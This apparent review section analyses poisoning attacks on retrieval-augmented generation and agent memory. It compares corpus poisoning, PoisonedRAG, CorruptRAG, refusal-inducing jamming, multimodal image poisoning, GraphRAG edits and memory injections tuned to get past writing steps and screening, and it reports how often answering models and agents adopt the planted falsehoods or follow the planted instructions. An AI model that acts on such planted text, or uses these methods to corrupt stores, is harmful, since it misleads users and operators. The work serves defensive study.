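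The figures for general poisoning vary more. With the same budget of 100 entries, exposure for E5 was 9.5 per cent on MS MARCO and 45.4 per cent on Natural Questions. For MiniLM, it was 0.9 per cent on MS MARCO and 3.7 per cent on Natural Questions. Exposure also depends on the cut-off. On MS MARCO, planted entries reached E5's top 100 for 56 per cent of questions, so a system that fetches 100 candidates for a reranker would have poisoned entries among them more often than not, although the reranker might discard them.

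Ben-Tov and Sharif also simulated an attacker who could place vectors exactly at the positions given by the averaging result, without having to find words that produce them. With 100 such vectors, exposure on general questions would be 81.1 per cent for Arctic and 47.1 per cent for E5, several times what the real entries achieved. For MiniLM and aMPNet it would be only 1.3 and 1.1 per cent. Better methods of writing the entries could therefore make general attacks on Arctic and E5 much stronger. On MiniLM and aMPNet the questions are too spread out for 100 entries, and an attacker would have to plant more.

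### Why some retrievers resist better

Ben-Tov and Sharif link a retriever's weakness to dot-product scoring and to how tightly its vectors cluster. The link with scoring depends heavily on Contriever. At the topic level with ten entries, average exposure was 79 per cent for the four dot-product retrievers and 52 per cent for the five cosine ones. Without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average is 58 per cent, and both remaining retrievers, ANCE and mMPNet, resisted the attack better than Arctic and E5, which use cosine.

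Among the cosine retrievers, clustering is the likelier explanation, but five retrievers are not many, and Arctic fits the pattern poorly. The average cosine between an unrelated toxic statement and a question was 0.17 on Arctic and 0.40 on GTR-T5, which suggests that Arctic's vectors are less clustered, yet exposure on Arctic was far higher. (This is a rough comparison, because Ben-Tov and Sharif measured clustering on random pairs of texts.)

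Training may also matter. Contriever was the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MS MARCO questions, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are weaker on kinds of questions they were not trained on.

Newer encoders built on language models are not clearly safer. With ten entries per topic, average exposure was 43 per cent on Qwen3-Embedding and 20 per cent on Stella, lower than on any of the nine. Ben-Tov and Sharif think an attack adjusted to larger models would do better against Stella. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* also reports that exposure to white-box poisoning varies substantially between such retrievers, and between datasets and budgets.

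For the town council, the choice of retriever matters most against an attacker who wants to spoil answers in general, because exposure to that attack ranged from 0.5 to 94 per cent between retrievers. The choice does not protect the Saturday question from an attacker who has the retriever's parameters and knows the question's wording.

### Knowing only some of the words

An attacker who can guess a few of a question's words knows more than its topic but less than its full wording. Sung and colleagues tested this on 623 questions from two scientific collections: 300 from SciFact, which has 5,183 documents, and 323 from NFCorpus, which has 3,633. Their attacker cannot access the retriever's parameters and plants five entries for a question, containing none, two, four or all of its terms. A term is a distinct word of at least three letters that occurs in the collection, excluding common words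 such as "the". In the tests below, the experimenters drew the two or four terms at random.

The retriever combined BM25, which matches words, with latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method that also relates words that tend to occur in the same documents. A question counted as exposed if an entry planted for it ranked in the top ten.

| Questions | Average number of terms | Two terms: share of the question known | Two terms: exposure | Four terms: share of the question known | Four terms: exposure |
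|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, long (162) | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| SciFact, all (300) | 8.3 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all (323) | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

On NFCorpus, two terms appear to be almost as good as the whole question (91.0 per cent exposure) because the median question has only two terms. An attacker with two terms has all the terms in 57.6 per cent of the questions, and with four terms this rises to 90.7 per cent, so for most questions the test measured full knowledge instead of the partial knowledge it was meant to measure.

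The same thing would happen on the council's website. "What time does the Elm Street library close on Saturday?" has about six terms, so an attacker who guesses two of them has a third of the question. If the resident types "library hours" instead, guessing two terms gives the attacker the whole query.

The 162 long questions, each with at least eight terms, are the fairer test. An attacker who knew a fifth of the terms achieved 39.5 per cent exposure, and one who knew two fifths achieved 89.5 per cent. So an attacker doesn't need the exact wording, but knowing more of the terms increases exposure substantially.

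A real attacker might do better or worse than this. Someone who knows the topic would tend to guess its most distinctive words, such as "library", while a random draw may pick words that have little to do with the subject. But SciFact is tiny. In a store of millions, the planted entries would have to outrank many more genuine documents that contain the same two words.

Sung and colleagues planted entries that only repeated the full question. On BGE-small, a neural retriever that scores by cosine similarity, exposure was 100 per cent on both collections. Such entries are easy to recognise, and a simple word-overlap filter can remove them.

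### Five entries or fifteen hundred

Sung and colleagues used the full wording of the questions to compare a narrow attack with a broad one. Each entry in the store was a question followed by an instruction from a set of standard test attacks. In the narrow attack, the store contained only the five entries written for the question under test. They ran this attack for each question in turn and averaged the results. In the broad attack, the store contained five entries for every question at once.

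They measured the damage with nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a common score for the quality of a ranking. It rewards relevant documents and gives less credit the lower they appear:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rel}_i$ is the relevance of the document in position $i$, and $Z$ is the sum for the best possible ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.36 when it comes sixth and 0 when it is not in the top ten.

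| Hybrid retriever | Planted entries | Share of the store | nDCG | Questions with relevant evidence in the top ten | Planted entries in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, no poison | 0 | 0 | 0.465 | 66.3% | 0 |
| SciFact, one question | 5 | 0.10% | 0.183 | 54.7% | 5.0 |
| SciFact, all 300 questions | 1,500 | 22.45% | 0.138 | 41.0% | 6.3 |
| NFCorpus, no poison | 0 | 0 | 0.267 | 62.2% | 0 |
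| NFCorpus, one question | 5 | 0.14% | 0.160 | 55.1% | 4.2 |
| NFCorpus, all 323 questions | 1,615 | 30.77% | 0.138 | 52.0% | 6.2 |

On SciFact, five entries cut nDCG for the attacked question from 0.465 to 0.183. Planting 1,500 lowers it a little further, to 0.138, because entries written for other questions also start to appear in the top ten. The loss per question grows by about a sixth with 300 times as many entries. Almost all of the additional damage from the other 1,495 entries is to the other 299 questions, at five entries each.

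The poisoned share of the store is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because the attacker has to write each entry and get it past any checks, whatever the size of the store. In SciFact, which is small, 1,500 entries make up more than a fifth of the store, but in MS MARCO they would make up 0.017 per cent.

Sung and colleagues' broad attacker also knows all 300 questions word for word. This is question-targeted poisoning repeated 300 times, and it would not cover a question missing from the list. Ben-Tov and Sharif's general attack reaches unforeseen questions with only 100 entries, but it needs the retriever's parameters, and its exposure stayed below 20 per cent on seven of the nine retrievers. Each entry against E5 takes about 55 minutes to compute on one graphics card, so 100 take nearly four days. If their attacker had known all 7,000 or so test questions in advance, one tuned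 entry for each would probably have exposed nearly all of them, but this would have required 70 times as many entries.

On SciFact, one planted entry per question was enough for 100 per cent exposure, but adding more entries damaged the ranking further. nDCG was 0.328 with one entry, 0.232 with three and 0.183 with five.

### What exposure leaves out

nDCG can fall without making the answer worse. With five entries planted for one SciFact question, the score fell to 39 per cent of its original value, close to what would happen if those entries pushed a relevant page from first place to sixth. The page would still be in the top ten, and relevant evidence remained there for 54.7 per cent of questions, compared with 66.3 per cent before the attack. A model that receives all ten entries might still find the right answer, but if the council's assistant passes on only the top five, the model would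 not receive the page in sixth place.

Poisoned entries can also appear often in search results while barely displacing the genuine ones. In another experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif used ten entries to promote an invented phone brand in searches with E5. The brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2 per cent of test questions about buying a phone, but the share of questions with an iPhone passage in the top ten only fell from 77.5 to 75.0 per cent. This would be a success for an attacker with something to advertise, but it hardly degrades the search.

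Sung and colleagues' entries contained no false claim about the question's subject, so their exposure figures do not measure how often a model would adopt such a claim.

Ben-Tov and Sharif did measure the effect on answers in one small test. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books into Open WebUI, a chat application that used MiniLM to retrieve the top three entries for GPT-4o-mini, and planted ten entries that disparaged Harry. They had tuned these entries on search questions from MS MARCO, not on the 20 questions they later asked. A planted entry reached the model for 13 of the 20 questions, and seven answers were negative about Harry, compared with none before the attack. Roughly half of the exposures changed the tone of the answer, but 20 questions are too few for a reliable rate, and an opinion about a fictional character is easier to adopt than a false fact that the other entries contradict.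 The scoring also involved judgement, since one answer counted as negative repeated the planted insult but attributed it to the context provided and added that opinions about Harry vary.

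## Experiments on document collections: how often each goal is reached

An end-to-end test puts a question to the whole system and scores the final answer, so the result depends on both what the retriever selects and what the model does with it. In the best-known test of this kind, Zou and colleagues in 2024 planted five false texts for each chosen question in stores of millions of passages, and the system gave the attacker's answer about 90 per cent of the time. The retriever passed five entries per question to the model, so the planted texts could fill the whole top-k and leave the model with no genuine text.

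Later tests of PoisonedRAG have produced lower success rates. Zhang and colleagues ran the original code on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model, and measured a success rate of 62 per cent. On average, 4.8 of the five retrieved texts were planted, so retrieval doesn't explain the gap. The model still answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly, presumably because it used its own knowledge or because the planted texts were unconvincing.

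Zhang and colleagues suspect that the success rate was only 62 per cent because of the model that wrote the false texts. PoisonedRAG asks a second language model for a text, checks whether that model then gives the false answer, and tries again if it doesn't. GPT-4o-mini often ran out of attempts. With GPT-4.1, the success rate was about 20 per cent higher. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attack on Natural Questions costs $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. Even with GPT-4, that is about $4 a question, so the 62 per cent reached with the cheapest model understates what the method can achieve. Nobody can repeat the original test exactly, because Zou and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available.

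### One planted entry per question

PoisonedRAG works best when planted texts outnumber the genuine evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* argues that planting so many texts takes a lot of effort and makes detection more likely. Its own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question. The text presents the correct answer as out of date and the attacker's answer as its replacement, so that the model will use the attacker's answer despite the genuine texts beside it. The attacker therefore needs the correct answer as well as the question, but can usually get the answer by asking the system beforehand.

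CorruptRAG has two versions. CorruptRAG-AS follows a fixed template. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose, which is meant to extend the falsehood to related questions.

In the main test, every attack could plant only one text for each of 100 questions. The retriever was Contriever with dot-product scoring, and $k$ was 5. These are the results on Natural Questions:

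| Attack | Planted text retrieved | Attacker's answer: GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 99% | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| Prompt injection | 90% | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 98% | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 98% | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Corpus poisoning | 100% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Corpus poisoning has the best retrieval figure but by far the worst success rate. In this test the attacker tuned each text to a single question, a much easier task than the one Zhong and colleagues attempted, and the retriever returned the text every time. But the text contains no claim for the model to repeat. On the other two datasets, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the success rate was between 1 and 10 per cent.

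Even these few successes may be coincidences, because a model that answers wrongly will sometimes give the attacker's answer by chance. In one control test by Ha and colleagues, which used different questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 4.8 per cent of the time even though it never retrieved the poisoned entries.

Corpus poisoning might still make answers worse by pushing genuine passages out of the top five. We can't tell from the comparison, because it measured how often the system gave the attacker's answer, not how often it gave the correct one. With one planted text, four places remain for genuine passages, so the damage was probably small.

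PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG show a milder form of the same gap between retrieval and adoption. The retriever returned their texts almost equally often, but CorruptRAG's success rate was 26 to 40 percentage points higher, depending on the model and version. The difference comes from the content of the texts. CorruptRAG also did about as well when the retriever returned 30 texts as when it returned five, so a single text of this kind can determine the answer even when it is far outnumbered.

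PoisonedRAG's 69 per cent with GPT-4o-mini is higher than the 62 per cent that Zhang and colleagues got from the same model with five texts per question. The additional texts are unlikely to have made the attack less successful. The seven-point gap may only reflect the different question samples and similarity measures used in the two tests.

### More correct text in the store

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks on five question-answering datasets and two enlarged versions of each, 15 datasets in all. They used 100 questions for each of three categories: chosen answers, refusals, and refusals with a trigger. For the enlarged versions, GPT-4o-mini wrote either five or 30 additional texts supporting the correct answer to each question. The retriever was again Contriever with $k=5$, but with cosine scoring.

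The table shows three of the attacks on Natural Questions. JamInject plants an instruction to refuse. The middle column shows an average number of entries, calculated from the benchmark's retrieval score. The highest scores are possible only if the attacker plants five entries per question, so CorruptRAG used five here instead of one.

| Attack | Correct texts added per question | Poisoned entries in the top five | Attacker's output | Correct answers |
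|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 0 | 4.8 | 62% | 27% |
| | 5 | 2.4 | 11% | 65% |
| | 30 | 1.0 | 3% | 89% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 0 | 4.8 | 88% | 4% |
| | 5 | 2.0 | 50% | 36% |
| | 30 | 0.9 | 20% | 74% |
| JamInject (refusal) | 0 | 3.8 | 85% | 15% |
| | 5 | 0.3 | 3% | 97% |
| | 30 | 0.1 | 2% | 98% |

In the original store, the retriever finds only one text with the correct answer for most questions, and five planted texts easily push it out of the top five. Adding correct texts weakens all three attacks. JamInject's texts almost disappear from the top five, so the model rarely receives the instruction. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts still fill nearly half the places, but the model now receives correct texts as well and seldom gives the attacker's answer. CorruptRAG-AK's texts fill slightly fewer places than PoisonedRAG's, but the attack succeeds on half the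 questions.

CorruptRAG-AK also kept some of its effect on the other datasets. With 30 correct texts per question, its success rate ranged from 12 per cent on HotpotQA to 44 per cent on MS MARCO. Five people worked on both CorruptRAG and the benchmark, so these results don't independently confirm the method.

The added texts protected the system less than the attack success rates suggest. Without an attack, the system answers 98 per cent of the questions correctly in both enlarged stores. PoisonedRAG, which is designed to install particular answers, lowers this to 65 per cent with five added texts per question, but produces the attacker's answer for only 11 per cent. Out of 100 questions, the system therefore loses 33 correct answers, and in at least 22 of these cases it gives either a wrong answer the attacker did not choose or no answer.

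### Whether real stores offer this protection

Zhang and colleagues gave the added texts an unusual advantage by starting each one with the question itself, which is how black-box PoisonedRAG gets its own texts retrieved. Writing such texts requires knowing the question as well as the attacker does.

The council could do this for the Saturday question by publishing a page of frequently asked questions. Five ordinary pages that mention the closing time in passing would resemble the question less and might rank below the planted entries. The wording of the texts matters more than their number, since even the larger expansion adds only 3,000 texts to a store of 2.7 million. The experiment therefore shows what happens when correct texts compete with poisoned ones on equal terms, which an operator can arrange only for questions it has foreseen.

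Rewording a question can also hinder the attacker. Attacks did worse when Zhang and colleagues tested them on a conversational system that rewrites each question to include what the user said earlier. The researchers attribute this to the rewriting, because the search no longer uses the wording the attacker prepared for. If a resident asks about the Elm Street library and then types "and on Saturday?", the system might search for a sentence that neither the resident nor the attacker wrote.

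### What the refusal results compare

JamInject targets known questions, so its 85 per cent on the original store is not evidence about general disruption. The benchmark includes no attack that spoils answers to every question, and the trigger attacks come closest. On the original Natural Questions store, AgentPoison caused refusals in 99 per cent of cases, BadRAG in 35 per cent and Phantom in none. Zhang and colleagues had trouble reproducing the published results for BadRAG and Phantom.

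Of the three, only AgentPoison tunes its trigger to the retriever, so the best result depends on a phrase ordinary users are unlikely to type. With five correct texts added per question, the three rates fell to 5, 1 and 0 per cent.

### Both goals on one multimodal system

Ha and colleagues are among the few who have tested both goals on the same system. Their pipeline retrieves captioned images using CLIP, which represents text and images as vectors in the same space and compares a typed question with the images. Only some of the set-ups include a reranker.

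The test used 125 questions from the MultimodalQA dataset and 1,261 from the WebQA dataset. Ha and colleagues kept only questions that both of their answering models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, got wrong without retrieval. This ensures that the answers depend on the store, but it probably also helps the attacker, because a model that can't answer correctly without retrieval is more likely to repeat a false answer it retrieves.

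The localized attack plants one image and caption for each question, with a false answer in mind. The globalized attack plants one or five entries in total and aims them at every question. These results are for LLaVA without a reranker:

| Attack | Planted entries | Models the attacker can inspect | MultimodalQA: correct | MultimodalQA: attacker's answer | WebQA: correct | WebQA: attacker's answer |
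|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 59.2% | – | 26.0% | – |
| Localized | One per question | None | 41.6% | 22.4% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| Localized | One per question | Retriever | 11.2% | 56.8% | 16.0% | 23.0% |
| Globalized | Five in total | Retriever | 8.8% | – | 13.4% | – |
| Globalized | One in total | Retriever and answering model | 9.6% | – | 0.4% | – |

The localized attack's highest success rate in the main results was 56.8 per cent. An attacker without access to any of the models reached at most 46.4 per cent, in a set-up with a reranker. The attack was less successful on WebQA, even though the retriever returned the planted entry for 99.8 per cent of questions when the attacker could inspect the retriever. The answering model receives two entries on WebQA, so a genuine entry can accompany the false one.

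The attack also needs an image that supports the false caption. When Ha and colleagues put false captions on the original images, the system retrieved the poisoned entries for 43.2 per cent of MultimodalQA questions but gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8 per cent, the same rate as when it retrieved no poisoned entries.

On MultimodalQA, five entries aimed at all questions lowered accuracy slightly more than did 125 entries tailored to individual questions (the localized attack). Tailoring therefore brought no advantage in this system for an attacker who only wants worse answers. However, the localized attack made the system give the attacker's chosen false answer to more than half of the questions.

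In the two globalized attacks on WebQA, getting the model to follow a planted entry did more harm than displacing the genuine evidence. The attack with five planted entries displaced all the genuine evidence, yet the model still got 13.4 per cent of the questions right, about half its original accuracy. The attack with one planted entry left 44.9 per cent of the genuine evidence in place, but accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent because the attacker had also tuned the image to make the model reply "sorry".

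### How general the zero per cent result is

Ha and colleagues report that a single poisoned entry cut accuracy from 22.7 per cent to 0 in one of the 12 main set-ups for that attack, on WebQA, where Qwen-VL-Chat both reranked the entries and wrote the answers. In the other 11 set-ups, accuracy fell to between 0.1 and 23.2 per cent, still a severe loss in most cases.

The attack also requires full access to the models, and it worked much less well when the reranker and the answering model differed. With LLaVA as the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat as the answering model, accuracy on MultimodalQA fell only from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent when the reranker looked at images alone, and from 51.2 to 46.4 per cent when it also read captions. Accuracy on WebQA still fell by about half or more, from 20.9 to 11.0 per cent with images alone and from 21.7 to 5.8 per cent with captions. Ha and colleagues think that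 an image is harder to tune when the two models represent it differently.

The attack with five entries didn't have this weakness. It needed access only to the retriever and still reduced accuracy on MultimodalQA to 8.8 per cent with the mixed pair of models. For an operator, this result is more worrying than a chosen refusal.

### Why one image can reach so many questions

The globalized attack's results seem to contradict Ben-Tov and Sharif's finding that 100 planted texts reached fewer than a fifth of general questions on most text retrievers. Contriever's sensitivity to long vectors can't explain the difference, because Ha and colleagues score by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

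The most likely explanation is that CLIP places images and questions in separate regions of its vector space, so genuine images lie some way from every question, including the ones they answer. A poisoned image placed in the question region can be closer to all the questions than any genuine image is. Ha and colleagues found that their poisoned images were 31.2 per cent more similar to the questions than the correct images were on MultimodalQA, and 40.7 per cent more similar on WebQA.

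By the earlier formula, if many questions have an average cosine of $r$ with one another, one entry can reach a cosine of about $\sqrt r$ with each of them. That cosine exceeds a threshold $b$ when $r>b^2$.

At the text threshold of 0.68 that Pathak and Sharma measured, one text can cover a set of questions only if their average cosine with each other is above 0.46. If the best genuine images had a cosine of only 0.3 with the questions (a figure chosen for illustration), an average above 0.09 would be enough for one image. One image might then cover a set of questions far too varied for one text.

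Images are also easier to tune than text. An attacker can move an image's vector gradually by slightly changing the colour of each pixel, whereas changing a word in a text moves its vector abruptly. Ben-Tov and Sharif's simulation of freely placed vectors suggests that this difference matters. Ha and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, and tuning took up to an hour per set-up.

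The test also favoured the attacker, because Ha and colleagues tuned the globalized images on the same questions they later used to measure the damage. The attack still worked on paraphrases of those questions, but they didn't test it on new ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the attacker's questions separate from the test questions. An image tuned on 1,261 WebQA questions would probably transfer to similar ones, since the average of the tuning questions should lie close to the average of new questions from the same source. How far it would transfer to other kinds of question is unknown.

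The store was probably also small. Ha and colleagues built it from the images that belong to the benchmark questions, one for each MultimodalQA question and often two for each WebQA question. If it contained nothing else, it held at most a few thousand entries. In a store of millions, a question would be more likely to have a close match among the genuine images, and the threshold would be higher.

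The globalized images transferred less well than the localized ones to two other retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. An image that shows something relevant to a question may stay somewhat similar to it under another encoder, whereas an image tuned from noise is similar only because it was fitted to the original encoder.

The attack can still do harm, but it exploits a weakness in comparing typed questions with images, so we can infer little from it about a text-only store such as the council's.

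### One text for several questions

Geng and colleagues tried something similar with text. Their attack, UniC-RAG, sorts 500 varied questions into 100 groups of similar questions and plants one text per group, so each text has to reach five questions on average. The attacker knows the questions and the retriever's parameters. By default, the planted texts are meant to make the model include a link to a website the attacker chose.

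The retriever was Contriever with dot-product scoring, and Llama-3-8B generated the answers. The table shows the results for a top-k of five. It includes jamming for comparison, with one text for each of the 500 questions.

| Store | Corpus poisoning, 100 texts: exposure | Corpus poisoning: success | UniC-RAG, 100 texts: exposure | UniC-RAG: success | Jamming, 500 texts: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
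| Natural Questions | 69.4% | 0% | 94.2% | 82.2% | 97.2% |
| HotpotQA | 99.0% | 0% | 99.6% | 90.8% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 54.4% | 0% | 84.4% | 73.2% | 84.0% |
| Wikipedia (47.8 million texts) | 68.8% | 0% | 87.6% | 68.2% | 93.2% |

Poisoned documents are again retrieved without affecting the output in the intended way. With UniC-RAG, replies to between 78 and 91 per cent of exposed questions contained the attacker's link. Inserting a link is easier than inserting a false fact because the link doesn't have to contradict anything. The scoring only checks whether the link appears in the reply, so a correct answer could still count as a successful attack.

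Attacks with other aims give a better idea of the damage to answers. On HotpotQA, three versions that aimed to make the model refuse succeeded on 85.0 to 85.6 per cent of questions. Versions that aimed to make it output a harmful computer command succeeded on 45.6 to 56.8 per cent. The refusal versions caused wide disruption through text, since the 500 questions cover many subjects and most received the same useless reply.

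UniC-RAG needs fewer texts, so it is the better choice for an attacker who can plant only 100. Jamming with 500 texts did better on every store than UniC-RAG with 100, and it didn't need the retriever's parameters because each text contained the wording of its question. For an attacker who can plant 500 texts and knows the questions, jamming is simpler and works at least as well.

The choice of retriever makes these results hard to generalise. When Geng and colleagues grouped the Natural Questions queries at random, exposure was still 72.2 per cent, probably because Contriever scores by dot product.

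HotpotQA was even easier to attack. PoisonedRAG texts written for 100 of the 500 questions reached 69.2 per cent of the full set, even though each text targeted only one question. On the other three stores, the same method reached 16 to 17 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected if each text reached only its own question. High success on HotpotQA with Contriever is therefore weak evidence that an attack can cover many questions.

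### Poisoning a graph built from documents

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) tests both goals on GraphRAG, in which a language model first turns documents into a graph of linked facts. The attacker changes words in the source documents instead of adding new documents. The targeted attack, TKPA, rewrites passages that affect vulnerable points in the graph and produced the chosen answer in 93.1 per cent of cases. The universal attack, UKPA, changes words that the graph's links depend on, such as pronouns. Changing fewer than 0.05 per cent of the words lowered accuracy from 95 to 50 per cent.

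UKPA avoids the main difficulty of general poisoning, which is having to place an entry near every question. It instead damages links that many answers depend on before anyone asks a question. But the two percentages measure different things, so they can't show which goal is easier. UKPA also requires the attacker to edit existing documents, which someone who can only submit a new page to the council's store can't do.

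### Several attackers and newer models

All the success rates so far are for a single attacker. *PoisonArena* (2025) tests several attackers planting different false answers to the same question, and finds that many methods that succeed alone fail against rivals. At most one attacker can get its answer accepted, and each planted text can make the model less likely to accept the others.

When attackers compete over the same question, success rates measured separately for each attacker would understate the damage. Suppose one attacker wants the council's assistant to say that the library closes at 1 pm and another wants it to say 3 pm. If each succeeds half the time, both have an attack success rate of 50 per cent, but the resident never gets the right answer. PoisonedRAG's success rate also understated the damage when correct texts lowered it without restoring accuracy.

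Another reason for caution with the numbers is that the answering models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found all of them vulnerable, but Anthropic's Claude was markedly more resistant than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a specific answer. Changing the model can therefore lower the success rate even when the retriever returns the same poisoned text. The retrieval results should stay valid longer, because changing the answering model does not affect which entries the retriever ranks first.

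## Experiments on the long-term memory of AI agents

An agent's memory grows with use, while a document collection usually stays the same from one question to the next. The agent saves some of what it learns from its user, web pages and tools (other programs whose output it receives) for later sessions. An attacker can therefore add text to the memory without write access if the agent reads that text and saves it.

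As described earlier, the attacker's text has to survive the writing step, reach the model in a later session and change what the agent does:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Someone who can add pages to a document collection chooses the text that gets stored. In an agent, the stored text depends on how the memory system selects and rewrites what the agent reads, so an attacker benefits from knowing how that system works as well as which question to expect. The attacker needs to know less about when the question will be asked, because a saved note can affect any session until someone deletes it.

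### Three false statements per question

In August 2026, Karunanidhi measured how much a few plain falsehoods harm the answers of an assistant that remembers its conversations. He drew 120 of the 500 questions in LongMemEval, each of which has its own chat history of about 50 sessions. The memory system stores each exchange between user and assistant as one entry, about 250 per question. It retrieves 15 entries and passes them to Claude Sonnet 5, which must answer from those entries alone or decline.

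A smaller model received each question with its true answer. In a single pass, it invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges that state it. One set states the wrong number of Spotify playlists for the user. The exchanges contain no instructions or trigger, and nobody tuned them to the retriever, but they reuse the question's key words. The 360 planted entries made up 1.2 per cent of the store.

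Accuracy fell from 85 per cent (102 of 120 questions) to 30 per cent (36 of 120). A planted entry ranked first for every question. Planted entries filled 20 per cent of the retrieved places, so all three reached the model each time.

Displacement explains little of this loss, because three poisoned entries leave 12 places for genuine ones. Karunanidhi later repeated the undefended attack with different provenance labels, which did not affect the ranking in that run. Accuracy was 32 per cent, but the retriever returned genuine evidence for 99 per cent of the questions. For some questions that draw on several sessions, it may have missed a piece of the evidence needed, but in most cases the model received both the true and the false answer.

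He attributes the remaining accuracy to the model's habit of abstaining. That can't be the main reason, because abstaining is correct only for the few questions that the history doesn't answer. In another of his tests, the model abstained almost every time and scored 4 per cent. Most of the 36 correct answers must therefore come from the model preferring the genuine evidence. The paper doesn't report how many of the 84 failures repeated the attacker's answer.

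### What the screening looked for

Before storing any entry, the memory system, Aegis, checks it for malformed input, secrets such as passwords, and typical wording of hidden instructions. An optional fourth check uses a language model to classify the text. The screening rejected none of the 360 planted entries.

These checks work on the attacks they were built for. With the language model switched on, they caught up to 83 per cent of test attacks hidden in tool output and 74 per cent of direct ones, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5 per cent on harmless text full of suspicious words. Without the language model, the false-alarm rate fell to 1.5 per cent, but the checks caught only 62 per cent of the attacks in tool output, all of them because the text contained something that looked like a password or key. Karunanidhi's abstract pairs the 83 per cent with the 1.5 per cent, although the two figures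 come from different configurations.

Karunanidhi argues that no detector can generally separate true statements from false ones by their text alone, because it would need an outside source to check them against. For example, a statement that gives the wrong number of playlists looks just like one that gives the right number. The argument is sound, and it applies to any screening that examines only the new text.

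### Aimed entries and general damage

The attacker in Karunanidhi's experiment wrote every entry for a known question, so this is question-targeted poisoning repeated 120 times, although reporting the result as lost utility makes it look like content-based poisoning. Each question also had a separate memory, so a planted entry could not affect any other question. The experiment therefore doesn't show what false statements aimed at no particular question would do.

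The 1.2 per cent is easy to misread for the same reason, because it covers the three entries among 250 used to attack one question. Attacking 100 questions put to a single memory of that size, at three entries each, would take 300 entries, more than the memory's genuine contents.

Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, the product he tested. His results were unfavourable to Aegis (its default ranking by provenance barely helped either), so bias in its favour is less of a concern. The attacker in his tests never adapts to the system, and one who tried several wordings would probably do more damage.

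Other features of the test favour the attacker. The attacker knows the question and the right answer, and the test skips the step in which the assistant writes to memory. The planted entries go into the store word for word, in the same form as genuine conversations, whereas an assistant that picked up a claim from a web page might save only a short note. The test also covers only one memory system, one encoder and one answering model.

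### Getting past the agent's own writing

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the writing step on five memory systems. The agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, does a series of tasks in areas such as banking and travel, one per session. In the first session, one tool result ends with an instruction from the attacker. Later sessions carry over only what the memory returns, so the instruction can affect them only through the memory.

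The table shows the results for 93 series of tasks, each within a single area. "Written" is the share of series in which the memory kept at least part of the instruction. "Retrieved" is the share of later sessions in which the memory returned it, and "followed" is the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved | Followed | Followed, tuned instruction |
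|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Mem0 and Graphiti have almost the same rate in the "followed" column, but for different reasons. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and this step lost the instruction in 39 per cent of the series. When the instruction was stored, Mem0 returned it in most later sessions. Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but returned it in only a third of later sessions, because it answers a search with short facts instead of the full record. In one banking series, Yang and colleagues found the instruction stored word for word, but none of the facts Graphiti returned mentioned it.

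For the last column, a second language model rewrote the instruction using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. In Mem0, the rewritten instruction got past the writing step 77 per cent of the time, up from 61 per cent. In Letta, retrieval rose only from 65 to 72 per cent, but the agent followed the instruction in 64 per cent of the sessions where the memory returned it, up from 24 per cent.

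The attacker knew the kind of work and the memory system, but not which tasks would follow or how the user would word them. When the researchers mixed the four areas in one series, the instruction mostly affected tasks in the area it was written for. The attack is therefore closest to topic-level poisoning, although it aims for a chosen action instead of a false answer. These rates don't carry over to falsehoods like those in Karunanidhi's test, because an instruction tells the agent what to do, whereas a false fact only matters when a question calls for it.

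### Links, copies and age

An agent's memory can sometimes return a planted entry that doesn't itself resemble the question, contrary to what the earlier analysis of retrieval assumed. Memora, for example, finds facts that match the task and can then follow links from them to the records of the original sessions. If the resident's assistant renewed a library card and read a poisoned page in the same session, a later question about the card could bring back the record of that session, including the poisoned text, even if that text has nothing to do with library cards. An attacker can benefit from such links without foreseeing the question.

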